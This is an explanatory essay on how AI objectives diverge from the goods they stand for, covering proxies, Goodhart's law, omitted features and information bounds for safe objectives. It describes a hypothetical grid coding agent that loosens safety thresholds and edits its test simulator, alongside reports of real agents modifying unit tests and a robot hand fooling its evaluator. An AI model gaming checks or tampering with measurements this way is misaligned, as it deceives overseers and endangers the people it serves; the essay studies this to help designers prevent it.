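# Tying an AI system's objective to the real goods it stands for

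## How an objective comes apart from what it stands for

An AI system that learns or plans needs an objective, which is a quantity its designers train or instruct it to increase. The objective may be points in a game, the minutes users spend watching videos, or the rating a human evaluator would give an answer. Few people want the quantity for its own sake. They want an evening well spent or a true answer, and the objective stands in for that intended good. An objective that matches the intended good imperfectly is a proxy. Almost all objectives are proxies, because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about.

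Recommender systems, a familiar example, often rank videos, articles and posts by measures of engagement. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) attributes part of the clickbait, misinformation and addiction online to the mismatch between engagement and things like time well spent. AI alignment researchers study, among other things, how to prevent such mismatches from doing harm, and whether that would still be possible with far more capable systems.

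A system that plans also needs a world model to predict what its actions will lead to. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines this as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on the agent's actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires only a sufficiently faithful simulator of whatever is relevant to the decision. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that the system needs to choose a safe action. A model that keeps only what is relevant to reward can therefore help the system earn a high score while lacking information it needs to act safely.

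Optimisation pressure is how far a system searches, or how far training pushes it, towards higher scores. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn it into a number, λ. Their agent starts from a default mix of policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), the best mix available to someone who knows neither the environment nor what the designer wants. The agent then moves to whichever mix maximises

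λ × (expected score on the proxy) − (distance from the default mix)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With λ near zero the agent stays close to the default. As λ grows, the distance term matters less and less, until the agent does more or less whatever scores highest.

The intended good often rises with the proxy at first. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation first improved and then reduced performance on a gold standard, a measure closer to what the designers cared about. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy still rises while the intended good falls.

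An objective is tied to the good it stands for if raising the objective does not reduce the good, even under strong optimisation and in new circumstances. The two need not match perfectly. An objective that no action can raise would also count as tied but would be useless, so a designer wants a tied objective that also helps the system do useful work.

A correlation in past data does not establish that an objective is tied to the good it stands for. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a designer who notices that an office-cleaning robot's success is proportional to the amount of bleach it uses. If the designer then rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The correlation was real, but it held among robots that were trying to clean.

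### A coding agent on the power grid

In a higher-stakes example from Marklund and colleagues, a utility company assigns a highly capable coding agent to develop and maintain the software that manages an energy grid. The intended good is, roughly, a safe and steady supply of power. The utility scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk.

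Both choices look reasonable. But most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent lowers the outage count by loosening the thresholds. It also edits the simulator so that the code keeps passing the simulation tests. The scores are now excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The agent is hypothetical, but Marklund and colleagues compare its edits to reports of real agents modifying unit tests (small automatic checks on code) to improve their benchmark results. Later sections return to this agent, using figures invented for illustration.

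An incompetent agent would have been safer. One that took random actions would struggle to get a single code change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. Because the danger in this example comes from competence, making systems more capable does not by itself solve the problem.

An omitted feature is something that matters to the intended good but is missing from the objective, the world model or the measurements. The repair depends on where it is missing.

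An outage count doesn't measure how close the lines and transformers are to being damaged. The agent's world model may correctly predict that looser thresholds will let equipment overheat, but this prediction doesn't affect the score, so it doesn't affect the agent's decisions. This is an objective gap, and the remedy is to give closeness to damage some weight in the objective.

Now suppose that the utility has done that, and has put a heavy penalty on blackouts. Suppose also that the agent learned its world model from records made under the old, strict thresholds. In those records no line ever ran hot for long enough to fail and throw its load onto its neighbours, so the model predicts no such cascade. The penalty never enters the plan, and the agent loosens the thresholds anyway. That is a model gap. (It is an addition to the original story. Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that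 knows its environment.)

Gaps in an AI system's model of the world can do harm even when its objective is sound. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives an example from Boston, where self-driving cars stopped in front of seagulls that would not leave the road. The instruction not to run into obstacles was what the cars' users wanted, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds. The developers later added it.

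The simulator illustrates a different problem, a measurement gap, in which a state of the world is missing from the measurements. A utility cannot measure the risk of a blackout directly, so it runs tests, and the score depends on the test results and not on the risk. When the agent edits the simulator, it is tampering, because it raises the score by changing the measurement while the risk stays the same or gets worse. A measurement gap can also do harm without tampering. *Law Informs Code* (2022) describes a robot hand trained to grasp a ball with rewards from a human evaluator, who watched through a camera. The hand did not alter the camera, but learned to hover between it and the ball so that it looked to the evaluator like a grasp.

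The first step in finding which gap led to a harmful action is to check whether the system's model predicted the harm. If it didn't, there is a model gap. If it did, the next step is to check whether the designers included the harm in the objective. If they left it out, the gap is in the objective. If they included it but their instruments failed to register it, the gap is in the measurements. More than one gap can contribute to the same blackout.

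Saisubramanian and colleagues draw the lines differently. They discuss a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and splashes pedestrians, and they blame the limited scope of the car's model, which doesn't account for how undesirable a splash is. But if the car can predict the splash and merely has no reason to avoid it, a better forecast would change nothing, and the objective needs repair. If the car's model doesn't predict splashes at all, adding a penalty for them would have no effect. Closing one gap can even make another more dangerous. For example, a grid agent with the same outage count as its objective but a better world model would find more thresholds worth loosening.

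An engineer could respond to these failures by locking the simulator and forbidding changes to the thresholds. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can typically patch an objective against a particular failure once someone has identified it, but they argue that the unidentified failures are too many to list and exclude in advance. This problem matters less when each failure is small and shows up early, because patching then works well, but if a utility first learns of a failure from a region-wide blackout, the patch comes too late.

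### Where the worry comes from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised this concern before most of the technology existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) started from checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and instruction. He expected learning machines to direct weapons one day, and thought they would have to learn from war games because nobody could supply enough experience of real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what a country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country. Wiener also described a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months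 earlier.

People remember Wiener's advice to make certain that the purpose given to a machine is "the purpose which we really desire", but they often leave out its condition. Wiener was speaking of machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere efficiently. If people can stop a machine in time, a wrong purpose is only a nuisance. Separate research programmes still study how to give machines the right purpose and how to stop them.

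The computer scientist Stuart Russell later gave a reason to expect bad results, not just useless ones. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he described a system that optimises over n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may not like the solution at all. If reducing a variable that the objective ignores raises the score even slightly, the system keeps reducing it until something else gets in the way. On the grid, the margin between a line's normal load and its breaking point is such a variable.

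Russell says only that this happens "often", and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that the claim is not obviously true in general. It is likely to hold where a system maximises or minimises something and thereby brings it to values that would not occur naturally. It is less clearly true where the objective only needs certain variables to take plausible values, although, as the post's title implies, holding a variable very steady is also optimisation and can be dangerous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have since proved that, under certain conditions, leaving out any feature at all leads to arbitrarily large losses.

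Amodei and colleagues turned the worry into engineering problems. They trace side effects to an objective that covers one task and gives no weight to the rest of the environment. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. Its designers could penalise broken vases, but they would also have to penalise damage to the electrical sockets and the walls. Reward hacking is scoring highly by a route that the designers did not intend, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess shuts its eyes. Amodei and colleagues attribute such cases to general causes rather than to designers who carelessly chose a poor objective. One such cause is that a robot can only confirm the state of an office through imperfect perception. The variety of their cases supports that view, and so does the grid example, where the utility made two defensible choices.

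### Goodhart's law

Economists have seen the same problem in human institutions. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Most people now know Goodhart's law in a looser form, that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

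The regressional variant is the mildest. If a proxy equals the good plus random noise, choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. Among the ten substations with the fewest outages last year, some will have been lucky. When the good and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, a substation that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but in this simple model a higher score still means a better substation on average. The designer gains less than expected but loses nothing they already had.

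Extremal failures, which can be harmful, occur when selection pushes a proxy into a range where its old relation to the good no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for will mislead anyone who uses it to estimate storm damage, even if such estimates worked well in ordinary weather.

In the causal variant, the intervention breaks the relation between the objective and what it stands for. Someone who builds many windmills in a region because its wind is strong may change the wind. A teacher who raises grades by altering the records makes the grades worthless as a measure of learning.

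The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own aims. The standard example, possibly a legend, comes from colonial India, where British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that these variants often occur together, as they do with the grid agent. Trouble on the grid leads to shutdowns, and shutdowns add to the outage count. The agent intervenes in the middle of that chain by loosening the thresholds, so the count is no longer a good measure of trouble. With the simulator, it does what the teacher did to the grades. Both are causal failures. From the utility's point of view, the case resembles the cobras, because another party exploited an incentive the utility had set. Strong optimization also takes the grid into loads that no one has records for, which is the extremal variant. For AI, Manheim and Garrabrant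 stress the amount of optimization power directed at the proxy, because a measure that holds up under weak optimization may fail when the optimization is stronger.

### The steps open to a designer

A designer who wants to tie an objective to the good it stands for can start by estimating how much harm it would do to leave out each feature, which can range from slight to ruinous. This estimate helps decide what the objective must cover. Including a feature is of little use if the system cannot predict it, so the designer may next have to expand the world model. The designer may then have to define the objective in terms of the state of the grid itself rather than test results that an agent can edit.

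The objective will still leave something out. To guard against omissions nobody foresaw, the designer can subtract an impact penalty from the objective, which grows with how much an action changes the world or what can still be achieved in it. The designer can also limit how strongly the system pursues its objective and add human checks, points at which someone approves, corrects or stops what the system does. The last step is to test whether the objective still tracks the good it stands for, ideally before the thresholds have moved.

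## Estimating what an omission will cost

Any objective a utility writes for its grid agent will leave out hundreds of things, and most of the omissions won't matter. The colour of the control-room walls can be left out harmlessly, but an objective that ignores how close the lines run to their limits could lead to a blackout. To predict which omissions matter, a designer needs to know how optimisation would change the omitted feature, and what people would lose if it changed that feature as much as it could.

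### What happens to an omitted feature

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of L features, scaled so that people always want more of each. Every feature has a lower bound. Because the features compete for resources, a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C rises with every feature. True utility U(s) also rises with every feature. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. The system then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

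In the paper's recommender example, the features are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that no feature can fall below 0 and that the platform starts with 1 for each proxy feature and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards the two proxy features, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four features stand at 5, and then falls. The system ends with the proxy features at about 7 each, diversity and well-being at 0, and a total of about 14.

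Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the system settles in some state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. Suppose it settled with well-being still above zero. Lowering well-being slightly would free some attention without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on well-being. The system could use that attention to increase ad revenue and so raise the proxy. The proxy was therefore not yet at its maximum, and the system had not settled.

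The proof assumes that the omitted feature competes for resources with something in the proxy. Repainting the control room frees nothing that would prevent an outage, so the agent has no reason to do it. The proof also assumes that freed resources can always raise the proxy score, which stops being true once outages reach zero. A designer can therefore begin by asking whether sacrificing the omitted feature would free anything that raises the score. Sacrificing the margin between a line's load and its breaking point would do so, at least until there are no outages left to prevent.

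### When the loss outweighs the gain

Omitting a feature from the proxy can be harmless, even if the system drives that feature to its minimum. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) gives a case in which x + y cannot exceed 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Gaining a unit of y means giving up a unit of x, but y is worth twice as much, so the trade raises true utility however far the system takes it.

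Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify a condition, which they call compactness, under which such trades must eventually turn bad. Ignoring the lower bounds for now, compactness means roughly that, for any utility level u, changing the state far enough in any one direction will either violate the resource constraint or push utility below u. Diminishing returns are a typical reason, since each further unit of resources spent on ad revenue adds less utility, while each unit taken from well-being reduces utility by at least as much as before.

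Under compactness, a system that optimises any proxy with an omitted feature will eventually push utility to any given level u or below, provided the omitted feature can fall far enough. Among the states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can still score higher by lowering an omitted feature and using the freed resources to raise a measured one. The highest scores therefore lie outside this set, where utility is less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that this guarantee fails without compactness.

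This sounds like a proof that every omission is ruinous, but the proviso about how far a feature can fall matters a great deal. Neth shows this with two features, which might be happiness (x) and beauty (y). A state is feasible if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

and neither feature is below 0. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. The system maximises x by cutting y to 0. Then 2^y is 1, which leaves 19 for 2^x, so x ends at about 4.25 and so does utility.

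Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). The proxy, the constraint and the final state are the same in both cases, and compactness holds in both, so the results differ only because the starting utility does.

Neth objects that compactness is too weak to explain when proxies fail. At (2, 2), compactness holds but optimisation still does some good, because y cannot fall below 0. If y could fall to −10, the system would lower it that far to gain only 0.07 in x, and utility would end at about −5.7. The theorem covers what happens when lower bounds are low enough, but a designer still has to find the real bounds.

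Neth also finds compactness too strong, since it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. Suppose utility can never fall below zero, and let u = 0. Every state then has utility of at least u, so the only limit left is the resource constraint. Compactness fails because that constraint never stops a feature from falling. But one could squeeze x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function without changing which states are better than which, and the proxy would lead to the same bad choices as before.

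Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. Optimisation takes all the omitted features to their lower bounds, so under this condition it cannot end in a best state. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted feature is above its lower bound today and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today's. Optimisation must then leave people worse off than doing nothing would.

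In the example, the best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. Minimal Balance therefore holds from either starting point, while Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). Neth measures the damage as ideal proxy loss and actual proxy loss. The ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best state minus the utility of the state the proxy leads to, which is 2.4 here. The actual proxy loss is today's utility minus the utility of the state the proxy leads to, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). A designer can also use the ideal loss to judge how much it would be worth spending to measure and optimise true utility instead.

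Actual Balance is the most useful of these conditions for an assessor because it requires an estimate of only the end state, not the route there. Suppose ordinary outages cost the grid's customers $10 million a year, so even a perfect agent could save no more than that. Suppose also that with the lines' safety margins at their lowest, the grid would have a 5% chance each year of a blackout costing $2 billion, an expected loss of $100 million a year. If nothing else of value changes, every state with minimal margins is at least $90 million a year worse than today, so Actual Balance holds and the omission is costly.

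The noise of transformer cooling fans is also missing from the objective. If the worst possible noise would cost the neighbours $1 million a year, and the agent can save more than that in outage costs without changing the margins, then Actual Balance fails for noise, though the utility would still have a net gain.

The conclusion about the margins depends on the guessed cost of a blackout. If a blackout cost $200 million, the expected loss would be $10 million, no more than the possible gain. All these results concern where optimisation ends up, and Neth points out that they don't show how fast it gets there, so an agent that the utility replaces after a month may never get near the bad state. Other forces may also keep the agent from reaching that state, but relying on them would be unwise.

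### How much information a safe objective needs

Neth's conditions help with a feature that someone has thought of. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask more broadly how much an objective must contain about people's preferences before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They measure this in bits, as the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. Any dataset or instruction from which the agent builds its proxy must be at least that many bits long.

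Their Theorem 1 is a lower bound:

bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × D(threshold ‖ reference value)

The threshold is the lowest average performance the designer would accept as safe, on a scale where true reward runs from −1 to 1. The reference value describes how well an agent would perform if it maximised a reward function unrelated to anything people want, such as a neural network with random weights. It is the average true reward under the best such function, plus half a standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be close to zero and well below what people have today.

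D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, this time between two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one with a probability equal to the reference value. For probabilities p and q it is

D(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because it takes more information to pick out something rare.

Attainability is the chance that an agent who knows the environment could bring about a given outcome, averaged over all the environments the designer considers possible. The theorem uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome. This term appears because the designer fixes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be reachable. A single safe outcome may turn out to be unreachable, so the objective also has to specify a second choice, a third and so on. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million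 chance of being reachable, the agent will go through about a million choices before finding one it can bring about.

A simplified version of the proof makes this exact. All outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only one group turns out to be reachable. The agent picks the outcome with the highest score in that group. Since the designer can't know which group it will be, the objective has to favour a safe outcome in a typical group. That takes about D bits per group. Rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with another, and the bits needed for each group have to be added together.

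With an attainability of one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 and a reference value of 0.01, D is about 2.33 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is roughly 0.3 megabytes, less than an ordinary preference dataset takes up on disk, but file size overstates how much such a dataset conveys about preferences. If a model wrote the answers and an evaluator only marked the better one in each pair, each comparison adds at most one bit, so the objective would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. A company could pay for that much labelling, though it would be a big job.

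The bound becomes prohibitive mainly when attainability is tiny, as these figures for a threshold of 0.5 show:

| Attainability | Reference value 0.01 | Reference value 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,300 bits | 5,600 bits |
| One in a million | 0.3 megabytes | 0.7 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.3 terabytes | 0.7 terabytes |
| One in a quintillion (10^18) | 290,000 terabytes | 710,000 terabytes |

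Dividing the reference value by a hundred little more than doubles the requirement, but dividing attainability by a million multiplies the requirement by a million.

For their coding agent, Marklund and colleagues count every complete record of future prompts, data and logs as a separate outcome. They suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of records. But the bound does not depend on the length of a record. If one record in a hundred were safe, picking out a safe one would take about seven bits, however long the records were. For D to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the reference value would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. A value that small is conceivable if nearly all possible records are worthless noise, but then the independence assumption becomes very hard to believe.

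Under that assumption, an agent that learns one record is bad learns nothing about any other, even one that differs only in its timestamp. Real reward models generalise far better. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result in Theorem 2, which divides outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound keeps its form, except that attainability is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a cell.

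They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, where the outcomes in a cell are either all reachable or all unreachable, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. But if reachability varies within a cell, the cell can be much easier to reach. In a cell of a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the chance that at least one is reachable is about 63%, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. "The lights stayed on all year" looks like a cell of this kind, since a competent operator can bring it about in almost any environment, by one route or another. The bound therefore depends heavily on how finely people's preferences divide up the world, which the theorem does not specify.

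The theorem's other assumptions also limit what it covers. It assumes that the objective ranks only outcomes, so the bound does not apply to an agent that learns to imitate approved actions. It also assumes that the set of reachable outcomes reveals nothing about which ones people want, but people built the grid to put a steady supply within reach. Finally, it assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so it does not cover revising the objective later, which Marklund and colleagues recommend studying. The theorem also does not cover holding the agent back, which they prove can beat the uninformed starting point.

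A lower bound can show that an objective contains too little information to be safe, but not that it contains enough, because a billion bits about the wrong things would also meet the bound.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The theorem requires a threshold between disappointing and catastrophic results. Marklund and colleagues first set it using the agent described above, which maximises an unrelated reward. They have since called this approach problematic because it depends on what such an agent would manage to do in the environment, which is far from obvious.

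Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use two other reference points. Baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is what they can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. To pin this down, the definition takes the course of events with the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for an η between 0 and 1, if

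V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

When η = 0, any result no better than the baseline qualifies, and when η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one.

They calculate both values for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid with one spot people want to be near and another they want to avoid. Human activity has already brought things close to the good spot and keeps bringing them closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is zero, because a path unrelated to people's wishes is as likely to pass near the bad spot as near the good one. An agent with an expected return of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

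An example from Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks, helps show why the drop deserves its name. Marklund and colleagues imagine a player who has spent a long time building a city. A program of 12 symbols can describe a world in which every block is random. Such a world contains no parks or houses, so the player would lose everything they made. For a player with a phobia of spiders, though, the worst case is a city of giant spider-shaped buildings, which a random world wouldn't contain either. Orthogonal value thus separates an indifferent agent from a malicious one. It depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the shortest program describes a splendid city, but Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological.

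The definition uses expected performance, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose the power grid is worth $3 billion a year to its customers and that the orthogonal value is zero, since a random arrangement of transformers and cables supplies nobody. The expected loss of $90 million from the earlier example makes the agent only 0.03-catastrophic. But in a year when the blackout happens, customers lose about two-thirds of the grid's value, so an assessor should report both figures.

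### Whether serious harm is the default

Designers also worry about omissions that nobody has listed, and for these they need some idea of how imperfect proxies generally behave. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the score as the good plus a discrepancy. They represent optimisation as keeping only the highest-scoring options, and ask whether a higher score among those options still goes with more of the good.

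How much harm an omission does depends on how quickly extreme values become rare in two distributions, that of the real good and that of the discrepancy between the score and the good. An extreme score requires an extreme value of at least one of them. If large discrepancies are much rarer than large goods, the top scorers are good, but if large discrepancies are more common, the top of the ranking fills with errors.

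How far a designer can safely select depends heavily on how the discrepancy between the score and the good is distributed. Suppose the score and the good have a correlation of 0.99 across all options. If both the good and the discrepancy follow normal distributions, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula implies that a designer can select down to about the best one in 50 billion before the correlation among the selected options becomes weak. If the discrepancy follows a power law, which makes extreme values far more common, their rule of thumb is to go no further than the top 14%. Under the same rule, a correlation of 0.9 limits selection to about the top half, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

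El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the Goodhart effect weak when further optimisation stops helping and strong when it does harm. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong effect is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The objective is already a proxy, and training adds further errors because data are finite, models have limited capacity and the search for the best model stops early. Even a perfect objective would therefore produce a system that departs from it. To avoid the strong effect, the discrepancy between the proxy and the good would need a thinner tail than the good itself. They consider this unlikely when the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves free. Nobody can calculate in advance when optimisation will start to do harm, because that would require a formula for the good, which nobody can write down.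 Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit optimisation.

The claim about the breaking point is hard to dispute, but the claim about the default is weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying theorems cover only specific families of distributions, and not knowing the shape of a tail is not evidence that it is thick. A system with many free dimensions has more ways to go wrong, but that doesn't imply that its errors follow a power law.

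Milder results are also easy to find. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, the good is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy has an exponential tail, which is thinner than a power law's. As selection gets stricter, the good rises and then levels off, at about 0.997 if the discrepancy's standard deviation is 1% of the good's. Optimising further wastes effort but does no harm.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the good and the discrepancy are independent. When both are normally distributed and the good varies more than the discrepancy, the good rises without limit as the score rises, even though the correlation between the good and the score approaches zero among the top scorers. They call this benign. It closely resembles the case of the lucky substations, except that the discrepancy need not be independent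 of the good.

They also construct a strong case, in which large discrepancies tend to occur where there is little of the good. The simple rule about tails does not hold in this case. Optimisation drives the good towards zero, and does so faster when the discrepancy's tail is thinner. A designer therefore needs to know how the discrepancies relate to the good as well as how large they get.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to strengthen the pessimistic case. It describes an agent that controls two railway switches and values three of the four possible settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes the trains collide. Twenty switches have about a million possible settings, and a single such mistake would still lead a strong optimiser to choose the crash. The paper proves that in a continuous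 world, disastrous proxies of this kind exist however closely developers require the agent's values to match people's. An agent can also fail when its objective omits nothing. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but weighs them wrongly, may give up satisfaction entirely.

But Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They call the proxy in their continuous proof "not particularly natural". It matches human values everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst possible state.

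The pessimists have a stronger case in the power grid example. Loosening the thresholds gives an excellent outage count in the configurations with the most hidden damage, so the largest discrepancies come with the worst outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the discrepancy's tail is thickest for the worst options, optimisation can make the expected good fall without limit. This can happen even if the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the good, so a test that measures only the average error and its spread would miss it. They add that an algorithm that changes its environment, as a recommender changes its users' tastes, may create thick tails that were absent from the test data.

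A strong effect is therefore a sensible working assumption when a system can bring about untested situations and the possible harm is large compared with the good at stake. This assumption is too pessimistic for a narrow task where both the harm and the good are limited. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common thick tails are in real applications. A utility could start by running a few thousand threshold settings through a simulator that the agent cannot edit, then checking the largest gaps between the outage count and the damage. If a handful of settings account for most of the total discrepancy, that is a warning sign of thick tails. If none stand out, the result is reassuring only about settings like those sampled, and a strong optimiser will search beyond them.

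## Deciding what the objective must cover

A utility that knows which omissions would be ruinous still has to decide whose losses its objective should count and find the goods that nobody thought to write down. It has to choose the people first, because most methods for finding those goods learn from what particular people do, write or say.

### Whose goods count

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, in which its goals are consistent with those of society and take into account everyone it affects. They imagine a developer, Mark, whose recommender raises both engagement and political polarisation. The same software could be a failure of either kind, depending on what Mark wants. If the polarisation dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he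 gave the system was too narrow for his own purposes. If he learns of it and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment.

In economics, a negative externality is a harm to people who neither agreed to it nor are compensated for it. Suppose that looser thresholds would save the utility $8 million a year but create a 5% yearly chance of a $2 billion blackout, of which the utility would have to pay only $100 million. The utility's expected loss from blackouts would be $5 million a year, leaving it $3 million ahead, while everyone else would lose an expected $95 million a year. An agent that served the utility's finances perfectly would loosen the thresholds. Learning the utility's wishes more accurately wouldn't help, because the agent already has them right.

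Counting everyone requires some way of weighing people against each other. A utilitarian would add up everybody's welfare, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls would look at whoever is worst off. The two may disagree about a plan that reduces outages in a city but increases them in a remote valley. Voting cannot always settle the matter either, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under modest conditions, no procedure except dictatorship turns every set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent social ranking.

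Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking, which covers only the choices that nearly everyone would rank the same way. A system is socially aligned if it never acts against that ranking. Nearly everyone would accept a few more short outages to avoid a regional blackout, but people may never agree on how much quieter substations are worth. People agree about most of the ruinous omissions, so this modest standard covers much of what a designer has to worry about. Rights similarly fix a few entitlements and leave other choices open.

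In the podcast conversation *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) argue that institutions already behave like systems with incomplete objectives. Daniel Schmachtenberger's example is an agency that works to end hunger and whose budget depends on how many people it feeds. It can improve its numbers with fertilisers that create dead zones in the ocean, even if nobody there is malicious. He argues that as an institution gets better at achieving a narrow goal, the harm outside that goal gets worse. Nate Hagens, the host, adds that markets don't account for the damage growth does, and compares AI to a turbo button.

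The mechanism is plausible, and resembles the way a system raises its score by sacrificing features left out of its objective. But the conversation includes only examples, with no measurement of how much AI speeds up the process. Schmachtenberger's point about competition is more useful to a designer. He says a culture that refused to yoke and beat oxen would have lost out to neighbours who ploughed and grew more food. Likewise, a utility that adds other people's losses to its objective may lose business to a cheaper rival that doesn't. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment will generally need outside rules as well as good design.

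### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Even an operator who wants to count everything will leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares writing an objective to writing a contract. A complete contract would specify what the hired party receives for every action in every state of the world. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that a complete contract for a language model would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output. Real contracts fall short because people can't foresee every contingency, drafting costs money, courts can't verify some facts, and the parties sometimes prefer to renegotiate once they know more. Each of these reasons has a counterpart in AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect gaps and look for the best incomplete objective.

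The best objective may omit something that is easy to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong incentives for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, which is a reason to pay teachers a fixed salary rather than a bonus for test scores. Similarly, a utility that can count outages but can't measure safety margins might do better with a weak reward for fewer outages than with a strong one.

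Contracts between people work despite their gaps because they also contain implied terms. A removal worker paid per box will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded per box has no such reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult norms outside their objective. They advise against building in a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, the vase doesn't matter unless the patients hold it sacred.

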